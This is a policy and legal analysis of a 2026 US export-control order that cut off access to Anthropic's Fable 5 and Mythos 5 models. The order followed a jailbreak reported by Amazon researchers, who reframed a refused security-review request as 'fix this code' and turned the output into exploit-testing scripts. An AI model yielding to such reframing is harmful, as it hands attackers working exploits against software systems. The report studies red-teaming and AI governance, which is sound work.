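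The Forum advises against relying on version 1.0 yet. It is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and plans to test the framework on different jailbreaks. A useful test would be to have graders from the developer, a rival company and a government body score the same jailbreaks without seeing each other's scores, and check how often they agree.

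## When a jailbreak justifies cutting off access

Even if graders agree on how serious a jailbreak is, someone must still decide how to respond. The most drastic response is a cut-off, which removes some or all users' access to a model on the market. In June 2026 the US government ordered one about a day after Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the jailbreak of Fable 5 with officials.

### The case for the June order

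A government that withdraws a model can restore access after a few weeks. If officials wait for certainty and the danger turns out to be real, the damage happens before they act, and they can't recall an exploit that criminals have already copied.

Anthropic itself had described the danger as serious. It had kept Mythos Preview from the public because of the model's hacking skills, and Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differed only in their safeguards. Officials who believed Anthropic's warnings had good reason to worry when somebody got past those safeguards. The Decoder's *US government forces Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* noted the irony that Anthropic now had to argue that models already on sale had similar abilities. Yann LeCun, Meta's former head of AI research, blamed the affair on Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering", according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's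 Missing AI Safety Playbook*. His complaint helps explain the order but doesn't justify it, since he thinks the danger was exaggerated.

Officials may also know things they can't publish. Cai and Haslett (2026), in *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*, report that the administration checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, and felt it had "proof". An unnamed US official said in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) that the government had also run its own tests, and that the NSA and CAISI had found Anthropic's first fixes inadequate. If that is right, the government had more evidence than Amazon's word. But the official gave no results and didn't make clear whether the tests came before the order.

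Withholding details of a jailbreak from the public is easier to justify than withholding them from the developer, which already has the model and has to fix the flaw. Anthropic said on 12 June that the letter gave no details of the security concern, and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. Officials could have shown any classified findings to a few Anthropic employees with security clearances, or to a judge in private.

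Anthropic also had a strong motive to play the flaw down. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had recently raised money at a valuation of $965 billion and filed paperwork to list its shares. It would lose a great deal by admitting that its newest product was unsafe, so officials were right not to rely on its judgement alone. But the officials weren't neutral either, because the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk. Senator Mark Warner, quoted by CyberScoop, asked whether the order was based on objective security concerns "or something else".

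### Whether Anthropic refused to act

An order cutting off access is easier to justify once a company has refused a reasonable request. Sacks said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A senior White House official called the export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours", a remark also quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

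Anthropic's account of the day is different. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 pm, gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and offered no further explanation. *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) reports that Amodei asked for more time and information but did not commit to pulling the model. The letter arrived at 5:21 pm, more than four hours after that call, which left time for both a 90-minute ultimatum and hours of pleading.

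A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the jailbreak or pause access. Anthropic could hardly have fixed it that afternoon, since a repair the government accepted took until the end of June. But it could have paused access, because it switched off both models within five hours of receiving the letter.

This is a fair criticism. If Anthropic had paused Fable 5 for two days while both sides studied Amazon's report, its customers would probably have lost much less. However, a company that pauses whenever an official phones with an unexplained concern lets the government withdraw products without evidence. Amodei's request for more information was therefore reasonable, and he could have also offered a short pause.

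### The case against

Anthropic objected that every developer's safeguards have narrow jailbreaks, so recalling models because of them would "essentially halt all new model deployments". According to The Decoder, Anthropic had invited the public to attack one of its specialised defences about a year earlier. The attackers completely broke it within five days, after more than 300,000 messages, and found a universal jailbreak.

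Cutting off access also takes the model away from people who use it for defence. Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, by Katie Moussouris, gives the most detailed public description of what Amazon's researchers did. They gave Fable 5 open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted flaws, and asked it to review both for security issues. When Fable 5 refused, they asked it to "fix this code" and, through several manual steps, turned the output into scripts that test whether the repairs work.

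Moussouris argues that no one can remove this ability without making the model worse at repairing software. She knows the subject well and sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department, which issued the order. But Anthropic chose to show her the paper, and she appears to be the only outside expert who has read it, so nobody independent has confirmed her description.

One detail in it counts slightly against Anthropic. On 12 June the company described the flaws that Fable 5 found as previously known, but flaws that researchers plant in new code aren't in any public database, so the model must have found at least some without having seen them before. The planted flaws may have been easy to find, though, since researchers often choose simple ones for tests.

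Cut-offs could also discourage people from reporting jailbreaks. Amazon told Anthropic about this one promptly, and the model was off the market within days of its launch. Herrera and Nolan write that Amazon employees joked that their company had "snitched". A researcher who depends on a model, or whose employer has invested in its developer, might keep quiet next time, and a developer might let fewer outsiders test its products. Moussouris describes a related problem with the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls. Its 2013 rules on "intrusion software" were so broad that they accidentally covered the reporting of software flaws, and negotiators spent years winning exemptions. So far there is little sign that the June order has reduced reporting, and Anthropic's bug bounty gives researchers a new reason to report jailbreaks.

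### The open letter

Stamos and other security specialists put several of these arguments to Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, in a letter sent on 14 June. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported over 40 signatories by that evening, including Moussouris, Sophos chief executive Joe Levy, computer scientist Paul Vixie and Chris Wysopal, co-founder of the security company Veracode. Heads of security at several large companies also signed.

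The letter's signatories asked the government to lift the controls and re-examine the analysis behind them. According to SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*, they argued that the jailbreak only enabled secure code review, which they didn't consider offensive. They added, as Anthropic had, that other models could do similar work. They also complained that the order took "the best models away from defenders" without any real risk to justify it.

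These claims weaken each other. If other models are about as good as Fable 5, defenders can switch to them and lose little. If Fable 5 is much better, defenders lose more, but attackers who jailbreak it also gain more. Both claims can be true only if Fable 5 was better at defensive work in general and the jailbreak unlocked only things that other models could do just as well. That is possible, but most of the signatories couldn't have known whether it was true, because they hadn't read Amazon's paper.

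Stamos told Axios that only the Mythos models could turn proofs of concept into fully autonomous attacks. He also said that nobody could give Fable 5 the whole Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and tell it to find every security bug. But Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so the limits he described come from the safeguards. His point is reassuring about this jailbreak, which Amazon didn't claim went that far, but the next one could remove those limits.

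### Whether common jailbreaks excuse a stronger model

A developer that releases a more dangerous model needs better safeguards to keep the overall risk the same, just as a gun shop needs a better lock than a garden shed. The fact that every model can be jailbroken doesn't excuse a model that could do far more damage once jailbroken.

Anthropic claimed to have done this, arguing in its 12 June statement that layered safeguards make Fable 5's risks comparable to those of models already on the market. This is a better argument than pointing out that every developer's models can be jailbroken, because it covers both what the model can do and how hard it is to misuse. It is also much harder to check, because testers can count the hours it takes to break a model, but no one has a reliable way to estimate the damage that would follow.

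The objection about halting all releases therefore applies to a rule that any jailbreak justifies cutting off access, but not to one that covers only jailbreaks giving attackers serious abilities they can't get elsewhere. It isn't clear which rule the government was applying. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass, which no developer can currently provide. But an official told Axios that only models at Mythos's level were a concern, which would exempt most of the market.

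### Whether availability elsewhere still counts

The case for cutting off access depends on how much harm it would prevent. If an attacker can get the same help from another model, withdrawing Fable 5 mostly leads the attacker to switch models, even if the other model is also unsafe.

If people can get the same help from another model, the argument against a cut-off is much stronger when that model has open weights, as Kimi K2.7 does, because no order can recall the copies people already have. If the other model is hosted, the government could restrict it as well, and developers shouldn't be able to defend their own unsafe products by pointing to their rivals'.

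Danny Jenkins, the chief executive of the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that people would eventually find these vulnerabilities without AI, but that a model finds them faster. A cut-off may be worthwhile if it delays attackers long enough for defenders to repair their systems, but Moussouris expects many foreign and open-weight models to match Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within months. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* likewise warns that the time to strengthen defences is limited.

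Defenders can make good use of that delay only if they keep their tools. The June order took Mythos 5 away from the Glasswing partners, so for at least two weeks, and in some cases longer, it slowed some of the people it was supposed to protect.

### A power to block, with rules attached

Anthropic doesn't oppose cut-offs in principle. On 10 June, two days before the order, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for the US to regulate frontier models roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Qualified third parties would test the most powerful models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release if the tests showed an unacceptable risk. Amodei also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

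Anthropic (2026) set out the details in its Advanced AI Framework. The rules would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A government agency could seek a remedy in four situations:

- the developer hasn't completed or published the required reports and evaluations
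- the outside evaluator wasn't qualified or independent
- the evaluator didn't get enough time or access
- the developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with the safeguards working

Remedies would range from fines to a ban on releasing further models and, in extreme cases, restrictions on a model already in use. Anthropic suggests several limits on the agency's power, which lawmakers could combine. For example, the agency might have to ask a court for each remedy. If a catastrophe seemed imminent, it could act first, but its order would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it.

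The proposal is poorly suited to the June case. An evaluator must have no financial interest in the developer, and Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so Amazon's report wouldn't have counted as an independent evaluation and someone else would have had to repeat the work. The framework also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but its definition of an incident doesn't include a jailbreak that hasn't yet caused harm. As written, the framework deals much better with a model that fails its tests than with a flaw discovered within days of release.

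The temporary order comes closest to what the government needed in June. It would let officials act the same afternoon and then require them to prove their case. A panel of on-call evaluators could reproduce a reported jailbreak within a day or two, which would give the court better evidence than two sets of unnamed sources could provide.

Rozenshtein argues in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that Congress must set meaningful standards and a defined process if Washington wants to switch models on and off. OpenAI's more limited proposal includes outside evaluation, but the evaluator couldn't block a release, as the Institute for Security and Technology points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

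Critics were likely to accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to protect its dominance, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The size thresholds partly answer this accusation by exempting small competitors, but they could also exempt a dangerous model made by a small company. Anthropic acknowledges that dangerous models may become cheaper to train and suggests lawmakers might later add a threshold based on what models can do.

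### Measures short of a cut-off

According to published accounts of the 12 June calls, officials gave Anthropic a choice between fixing the jailbreak and withdrawing the models. A government has several other options.

It could set a repair deadline and let the model stay available in the meantime. This makes sense when few people know about the technique and it doesn't unlock anything very dangerous. The deadline has to be long enough for a real repair, or the developer will block everything that resembles the reported technique. If Moussouris is right that some jailbreaks can't be fixed without harming defensive work, even a generous deadline could force a bad repair.

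The developer could disable one feature. Fable 5 already passed flagged requests to Opus 4.8, so Anthropic could in principle have sent all code-repair requests to Opus 4.8 for a few weeks. Programmers would have had a weaker assistant, but people using Fable 5 to draft contracts or plan lessons wouldn't have noticed. This only works if the jailbreak depends on a particular feature, which a universal jailbreak usually doesn't.

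Limiting access to verified users keeps out anonymous attackers while letting known defenders keep their access. It depends on good vetting, which Glasswing had trouble with. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, write that the administration approved a list of 111 organisations and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. They write that officials suspected one of them, a South Korean telecommunications company, of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. Before Fable 5 came out, the NSA was reportedly already pressing for emergency export controls.

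This history may help explain why the order covered Mythos 5. Glasswing partners already had that model without the cyber safeguards, so the jailbreak of Fable 5 gave them nothing new and was a poor reason to take Mythos 5 away from them. Doubts about who was on the list would have been a better reason, but the government could have addressed those doubts by removing particular organisations.

Closer monitoring disrupts honest users the least. Because Anthropic kept Fable 5's traffic for 30 days, it could search for earlier uses of the reported technique as well as watch for new ones. Such a search might have helped settle whether a Chinese-linked group had used the technique, as the government reportedly suspected. But a jailbreak that looks like an ordinary request to fix code would be difficult to find.

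### A worked decision

The choice between these measures depends on how much harm each would prevent and what it would cost. In a simple version,

net benefit = s × H − C

where H is the harm expected if nobody acts, s is the share of it that the measure stops, and C is the cost to legitimate users and the developer. H is the number of attackers, multiplied by the share who would succeed only because of this model, multiplied by the damage each would do. All the numbers below are invented, and they assume that the developer needs two weeks to repair the jailbreak.

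In the narrow case, someone finds that a hosted model asked to tidy up a file will also point out its security flaws. Other models give nearly the same help. Two hundred attackers try it, and ten of them (5%) succeed where they would otherwise have failed. Each of the ten does $1 million of damage, so H is $10 million.

In the universal case, someone posts a paragraph online that makes the model carry out complete attacks on company networks, which no other available model can do. If 500 attackers try it, 40% succeed only because of the model, and each of those successes does $5 million of damage, then H is $1 billion.

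| Measure during the repair | Share of harm stopped | Cost | Net benefit, narrow | Net benefit, universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring | 60% | $1m | $5m | $599m |
| One feature disabled | 90% narrow, 20% universal | $80m | −$71m | $120m |
| Verified users only | 95% | $200m | −$190.5m | $750m |
| Full cut-off | 100% | $300m | −$290m | $700m |

Monitoring with a repair deadline is the best response to the narrow jailbreak. A full cut-off would stop slightly more harm but cost thirty times as much as the harm it prevented. Limiting access to verified users is the best response to the universal jailbreak. A full cut-off is a fairly close second, and would be the right choice if the developer could not verify users.

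The answer to the universal case changes if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Suppose a nearly as good open-weight model appears, so only 2% of the attackers need the jailbroken one. H falls to $50 million, and monitoring becomes the best option.

Suppose officials have a report but can't tell which of the two cases they face. With these numbers, they should be at least 56% sure it is the universal case before limiting access to verified users. If the developer can't verify users, the only alternative to monitoring is a full cut-off, and officials should be about 75% sure before ordering one. An independent test that settled the question in a day would help both sides a great deal.

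The subject of a jailbreak can matter more than its breadth. Suppose a jailbreak unlocks only one answer, but that answer supplies a missing step in making a pathogen, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to an outbreak costing $1 trillion. H is again $1 billion. Monitoring would prevent very little of that harm because the user would already have the answer, so the government should limit access at once.

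## The legal authority for an order under US export controls

Congress hadn't passed a law authorizing the government to order AI models withdrawn, so the Commerce Department used export controls, which are meant to keep sensitive goods and know-how away from particular countries and users. The main legal dispute, which no court has decided, is whether those controls apply when a customer types a question into a hosted model and gets an answer.

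### How export controls work

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) is the main US statute on exporting civilian items that also have military uses. Under it, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The regulations cover goods, software and "technology", which Rozenshtein describes as any information necessary to develop or use an item that the EAR already cover. For a controlled machine tool, the regulations therefore cover both the tool and its plans.

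Most exports need no licence. BIS can require one by listing an item under an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) and naming the destinations the requirement covers. It can also require one for an unlisted item because of who is buying it and why. The exporter applies to BIS, and the State, Defense and Energy departments also review the application.

Under the EAR, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For example, if an engineer from China is employed at a Texas chip company on a work visa and a colleague shows her controlled production plans, the EAR treat this as an export to China.

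BIS can send an is-informed letter, the kind Anthropic received, without first publishing a rule and inviting comments. It has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the letters concern specific buyers that may be involved in work on weapons of mass destruction. The government keeps them private, and a broader public rule often follows.

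A chip seller who receives such a letter loses some customers but can still sell the same chip to others. The letter to Anthropic required a licence for every foreign customer.

### What the letter covered

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. The fullest account of its terms is HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a repost of a trade-press article, which lists four kinds of transaction that needed a licence:

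- sending or taking the models out of the United States
- sending them from one foreign country to another
- transferring them within a foreign country
- releasing them to a foreign person inside the United States

Anthropic described the order as covering "any foreign national", but the letter used the term "foreign person", which legally excludes lawful permanent residents. A German researcher at Anthropic could therefore have kept working with the models if they had a green card, but not if they were on a temporary work visa. The term is also broader than "foreign national" in one respect, because it includes companies incorporated outside the United States.

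Lutnick required an "individually-validated license", and the letter told Anthropic how to apply through BIS's online portal. Such licences are meant for identifiable buyers, so they were nearly useless for Fable 5, which Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. They could have worked better for Mythos 5, which only about 200 firms were waiting for. The letter of 26 June treated those firms roughly as identifiable buyers, but it removed the licence requirement for organisations named in an annex, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

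The June order had no end date. It was to stay in force until BIS sent another letter changing or cancelling it.

### A military-intelligence rule applied to everyone

One of the two provisions Lutnick cited was section 744.22 of the EAR, which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to a "military-intelligence end use" or a military-intelligence user. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the rule concerns users from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, whereas the order covered foreign persons from every country. The letter also didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the two models would serve.

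The order therefore applied to people the rule was not aimed at. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access while evaluating the models, and so did Canadian programmers building software for lawyers.

The government's best answer is that section 744.22 also covers diversion, in which a permitted buyer passes an item on to a forbidden one. For example, a Chinese intelligence officer could open an account through a front company in Canada, and login details are much easier to pass on than chips. Officials seem to have been considering diversion by 26 June, when Lutnick mentioned "diversion risks" in his second letter.

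But the risk of diversion doesn't explain why the order covered only foreign persons, since Americans can share passwords too. It also doesn't explain why the government initially applied the order to every country instead of only the countries listed in the rule and any buyers it distrusted.

On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick asking for the factual basis of the military-intelligence finding (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked who had tested the model and whether other developers would get similar letters, and requested answers by 26 June.

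The other provision, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), is part of ECRA itself. It allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It fits a new AI model better because it doesn't require a military-intelligence user. HEAL Security reports that the department had never applied it to a commercially available AI model.

The difficulty with this provision is procedural. The four lawmakers asked whether the department had gone through the interagency and public notice process that, in their reading, the act requires before the government identifies something as an emerging technology. The government could reply that an interim control is supposed to take effect before slower procedures finish. That is a reasonable reading of "interim", but it doesn't settle whether the government may skip identifying the technology.

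Both provisions let BIS require a licence for exports, re-exports and transfers. If giving somebody access to a hosted model is none of these, BIS cannot require a licence for it under either provision.

### Whether answering a prompt is an export

If Fable 5 runs in a data centre in Virginia and a Canadian lawyer in Toronto asks it to shorten a contract, the prompt crosses the border and an answer comes back. If a French engineer on a work visa in San Francisco asks the same model to explain an error message, nothing crosses a border, so the government would have to show a deemed export. In both cases, the legal question is what exactly Anthropic would have exported or released to the user.

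The model weights are the easiest thing to treat as an export. Rozenshtein calls them "the actual technology item itself". If Anthropic sent them to Toronto or installed them in a foreign data centre, they would leave the country in the ordinary sense. But neither the lawyer nor the engineer receives them. A control on the weights would mainly affect Anthropic's own foreign staff, some of whom the company might need to fix the jailbreak.

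The EAR's deemed-export rule may not cover access to weights, even by foreign staff. The rule covers technology and source code, the instructions that programmers write and read, but not object code, the version that a computer runs and people can hardly read. Weights look more like object code, since they are long lists of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. If a court agreed, showing them to a foreign employee in San Francisco wouldn't be a deemed export. However, BIS classified some weights as technology in 2025, and the Harvard essay also considers access to weights probably a release.

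The next candidate is the individual answers, which Anthropic plainly sends to users, so there is no argument about whether the user has received something. Rozenshtein suggests that an answer could be controlled technology if it contains information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as software for carrying out cyberattacks. Working exploit code written for a foreign customer might qualify.

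This theory covers very few answers, though. The shortened contract and the explained error message wouldn't help build a controlled item. Much security work might also fall outside it, because negotiators added exemptions for reporting software flaws to the international rules on intrusion software. The letter required a licence for the models, without mentioning any particular kind of answer or saying which controlled items the answers would help develop.

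Access to the running model is the only one of the three that would cover every foreign user, and it is the hardest to fit into the regulations. For the French engineer, the government has to show a "release". BIS explained in a 2016 rule that "merely seeing an item briefly" isn't necessarily a release, and that potential access isn't one either, because it doesn't reveal the underlying technology. Someone who chats with Fable 5 all day sees its answers but never its weights, architecture or source code.

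BIS's guidance on cloud computing also weakens the government's case. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the bureau's earlier advice that providing computing capacity "would not be subject to the EAR", since the provider ships nothing to the user. Fable 5 is a slightly different case, because cloud customers usually run their own programs, whereas Fable 5's customers use Anthropic's. But Rozenshtein notes that export controls haven't traditionally applied to foreigners using American software over the internet either.

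The deemed export rule doesn't apply to the Canadian lawyer because she is abroad. The government would have to show that Anthropic sent her the model, but Anthropic sent her only the model's output, a shortened contract, and the model stayed in Virginia.

| What the government controls | How well it fits the EAR | Who would be affected |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Well, if weights count as technology | Foreign staff who handle them, and anyone abroad who gets a copy |
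| Individual answers | Plausibly, for answers that help develop or use a controlled item | A small share of foreign users |
| Access to the running model | Poorly, because users never receive the model | Every foreign user |

The theories that best fit the regulations therefore don't support an order as broad as the one Lutnick signed. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as expanding export law to target "the mere usage" of AI models.

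### The government's best replies

The Harvard essay predicts that Commerce will argue that access can amount to release because of distillation (training a rival model on the answers). A foreign laboratory that sends enough questions may end up with a model close to the original without access to its weights. Anthropic can't easily dismiss this risk, since it has often accused Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek of distillation.

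The essay answers by pointing to the exclusion for object code. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct something like the source code from object code through slow, difficult work, but the EAR still don't treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. If the chance of such copying doesn't make that a release, it's hard to see why the chance of distillation should make one conversation a release. The analogy is weaker for people abroad, because sending them object code does count as an export.

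Distillation also fits the events of June poorly. It takes a huge number of questions, so the danger comes from a few very heavy users, and it doesn't require the jailbreak that Amazon reported. An order aimed at distillation could have capped the number of questions per user.

Another reply concerns the model's answers. Suppose some of what Fable 5 could write is controlled technology, and only the safety classifiers stop it from writing this for foreign users. If the classifiers don't work, BIS has to restrict every conversation because it can't know in advance which one will produce a controlled answer. Rozenshtein thinks the government would need a preventive argument of this kind to justify a blanket ban, and that its strength depends on how well the classifiers work, which the two sides dispute.

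This is probably the strongest argument for the order, because it connects the jailbreak with something the EAR arguably cover. But BIS's 2016 explanation again weighs against it, because an answer the model hasn't written yet is at most potential access to technology. The argument also needs evidence that the jailbreak produced controlled material, and Anthropic maintains that it produced a few minor flaws and one simple exploit demonstration.

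The government could also argue that BIS has some freedom to define "export". The deemed-export rule already treats sharing controlled technology with a Chinese national in Texas as an export to China, and the Harvard essay says that Congress appears to have accepted this by leaving the rule alone. Treating a remote session from Beijing as an export seems like a smaller step. However, the rule that Congress appears to have accepted requires a release of technology or source code. In 2024 the Supreme Court also told courts to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes, so a judge would decide independently what ECRA means.

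If the government did establish that users receive a model by chatting with it, section 734.7 of the EAR might still be an obstacle, because it exempts software that is already widely disseminated. The Harvard essay calls this a plausible way out for Anthropic. Anthropic's better argument is that users never receive the model, and it can't easily claim that while also claiming the model is already widespread. But the government has a similar problem, because if everyone who chats with Fable 5 receives it, Anthropic had been distributing it to the general public for three days before the letter arrived. The exemption would help Anthropic much less with Mythos 5, because only vetted partners ever had it.

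### Other laws the government might have used

BIS did once have a rule made for AI models. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips and created a classification, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of some advanced models. (The E marks the item as technology.)

This rule was still formally in the regulations at the time of the June order, though commentators on the order often describe it as already rescinded. The department's announcement of May 2025 was a press release about a planned rescission, as the law firm Pillsbury explains. BIS said it wouldn't enforce the rule, but it formally removed most of it, including the entry for weights, only on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Lutnick could in theory have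 tried to revive the entry in June, but he would have had to rely on a rule that his own department had condemned for stifling innovation, and the entry would have controlled weights, which Fable 5's users never got.

Sanctions law reaches further in some ways. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president restrict many dealings in which foreigners have an interest, including dealings that aren't exports. The Treasury Department has used it to stop companies from providing certain cloud-based services to Russia, which looks closer to cutting off a chatbot than anything in the EAR does.

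But IEEPA contains an exemption that ECRA lacks, the Berman Amendment, which bars the president from using the act to control "informational materials". Fable 5's answers are mostly text and arguably qualify. The Harvard essay considers the sanctions route even shakier than the export one. The Treasury has no close equivalent of the is-informed letter. An existing emergency order on information technology, Executive Order 13873, doesn't help much either, since it was designed for imports and calls for agencies to determine which countries or persons are adversaries.

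The Berman Amendment and the exemption for widely available software both reflect the First Amendment's protection of access to information. A challenger could also invoke the First Amendment directly. The order kept people from receiving lawful text on every subject because of what a few answers about software might contain. The government would reply that it was restricting a tool that can attack computers, for reasons unrelated to anyone's opinions. The order's breadth makes that reply harder to defend. Restricting only exploit code would have raised a much smaller free-speech problem.

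### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered closing the gap that makes the June order doubtful. The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to "remote access". Congress Docket's summary, *Remote Access Security Act*, defines this as a foreign person's access to an item under US jurisdiction through a network connection such as the internet. The Toronto lawyer's use of Fable 5 fits that definition fairly well if the model counts as an item. BIS could then require a licence for her use without having to show that Anthropic had sent her anything.

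The bill's supporters were more concerned with chips than with chatbots. Chinese companies that can't buy the most advanced American chips have rented time on them in other countries' data centres. The bill also wouldn't fix every weakness in the June letter. BIS would still have to explain why a rule on military intelligence in certain countries justified a ban on Canadians.

The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby News' *Remote Access Security Act*, and the Senate sent it to its banking committee. It still hadn't cleared the Senate on 17 November, when ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips* reported on it. If the Senate doesn't act before this Congress ends in early January 2027, the bill lapses.

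Rozenshtein takes the House's vote as a sign that lawmakers thought existing law didn't cover remote use. WilmerHale similarly points out that BIS lobbied for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the extra power. The government can answer that legislatures often pass laws to remove doubt, and that a bill that hasn't become law doesn't change what ECRA means. Still, the lobbying would make it harder for BIS to argue in court that it had the power all along.

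### The November rule on chips

BIS then went ahead without the bill, at least for chips. On 15 November it released a rule on remote access, which took effect on the 19th. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the rule's purpose as preventing the use of data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

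Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips abroad if they know the chips will go to a data centre that rents large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold for computing power is fairly low. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 95 ordinary servers, would exceed it.

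The rule doesn't apply to the June situation. It controls chips and servers, and according to the National Law Review article, its text doesn't cover computing power rented from a data centre inside the United States. The rule therefore doesn't cover a Chinese company that sends prompts to a model in Virginia.

The new rule shows that BIS now interprets its authority more broadly. The bureau used to advise that providing computing capacity was a service outside its rules, but it now claims that a 2023 regulation already prohibited some rentals of that capacity. The law firm WilmerHale doubts that BIS has statutory authority for all of the new rule. In a future case about access to a model, the government could cite the rule as evidence that BIS considers remote use part of its job. A challenger could reply that the rule, unlike an order about model access, depends on a physical chip leaving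 the country.

The same rule removed the classification for model weights, so BIS no longer has a list entry made for AI models, and an order against a future model like Fable 5 would probably have to rely on another letter. The rule also adds a power to send is-informed letters, but that power covers exports of "specified" items to certain persons or destinations, which is closer to the traditional use of such letters than to the June order.

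### No review by other departments

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, answered questions about the June letter at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that the letter didn't go through an interagency review and that Kessler said it didn't need one. He said other departments review licence applications, but BIS doesn't "necessarily go through the same kind of interagency process" for is-informed letters.

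Oddly, the State, Defense and Energy departments would have had a say if Anthropic had applied to let one Canadian firm use Fable 5, but none of them had to approve the decision that made such an application necessary for every foreign user. The arrangement makes more sense for the usual letter about a few Chinese chip buyers, where speed matters and few other people are affected. Kessler's answer also doesn't fully address the lawmakers' question from June, which was about the process for identifying an emerging technology under ECRA, not the process for sending a letter.

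Kessler wouldn't confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised the jailbreak with the White House. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks". When members pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said this was the job of CAISI, the department's testing body. He didn't say what CAISI had found.

Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to single companies instead of rules that apply to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before giving it more money for enforcement. Kessler replied that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security".

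### The Legion lawsuit

One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the government in the federal court in Washington on 23 June. Legion is a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. Its software runs on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes the complaint as calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", on the grounds that a company that falls behind while AI is advancing so quickly can't catch up.

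Legion asked the judge to set the order aside, and planned to seek a preliminary injunction to stop the government from enforcing it in the meantime. It argued that access to a cloud-based model isn't a release under the EAR. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), it also claimed that the order exceeded the government's authority under both ECRA and IEEPA, and that Legion had a contractual right to use Fable 5. Lutnick's letter relied on export law, but Legion also raised the exemption for informational materials in its complaint, presumably to stop the government from falling back on sanctions law later.

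Anthropic wasn't a party. It said only that it was grateful to the administration for working to resolve the matter quickly.

Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, and Legion then dropped the case. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) quotes one of the firm's lawyers, who said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". The withdrawal left open both that question and whether access is an export.

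### What limits court review

Legion's case would have been difficult even if the order had stayed in force. Most people who challenge a federal agency use the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a court strike down a decision that is arbitrary or poorly explained. ECRA exempts the department's export-control work from judicial review under that act, so a challenger generally has to argue that the agency clearly exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution. The argument that access isn't an export fits the first of these grounds, but it is much harder to argue that BIS had the power and used it for a bad reason.

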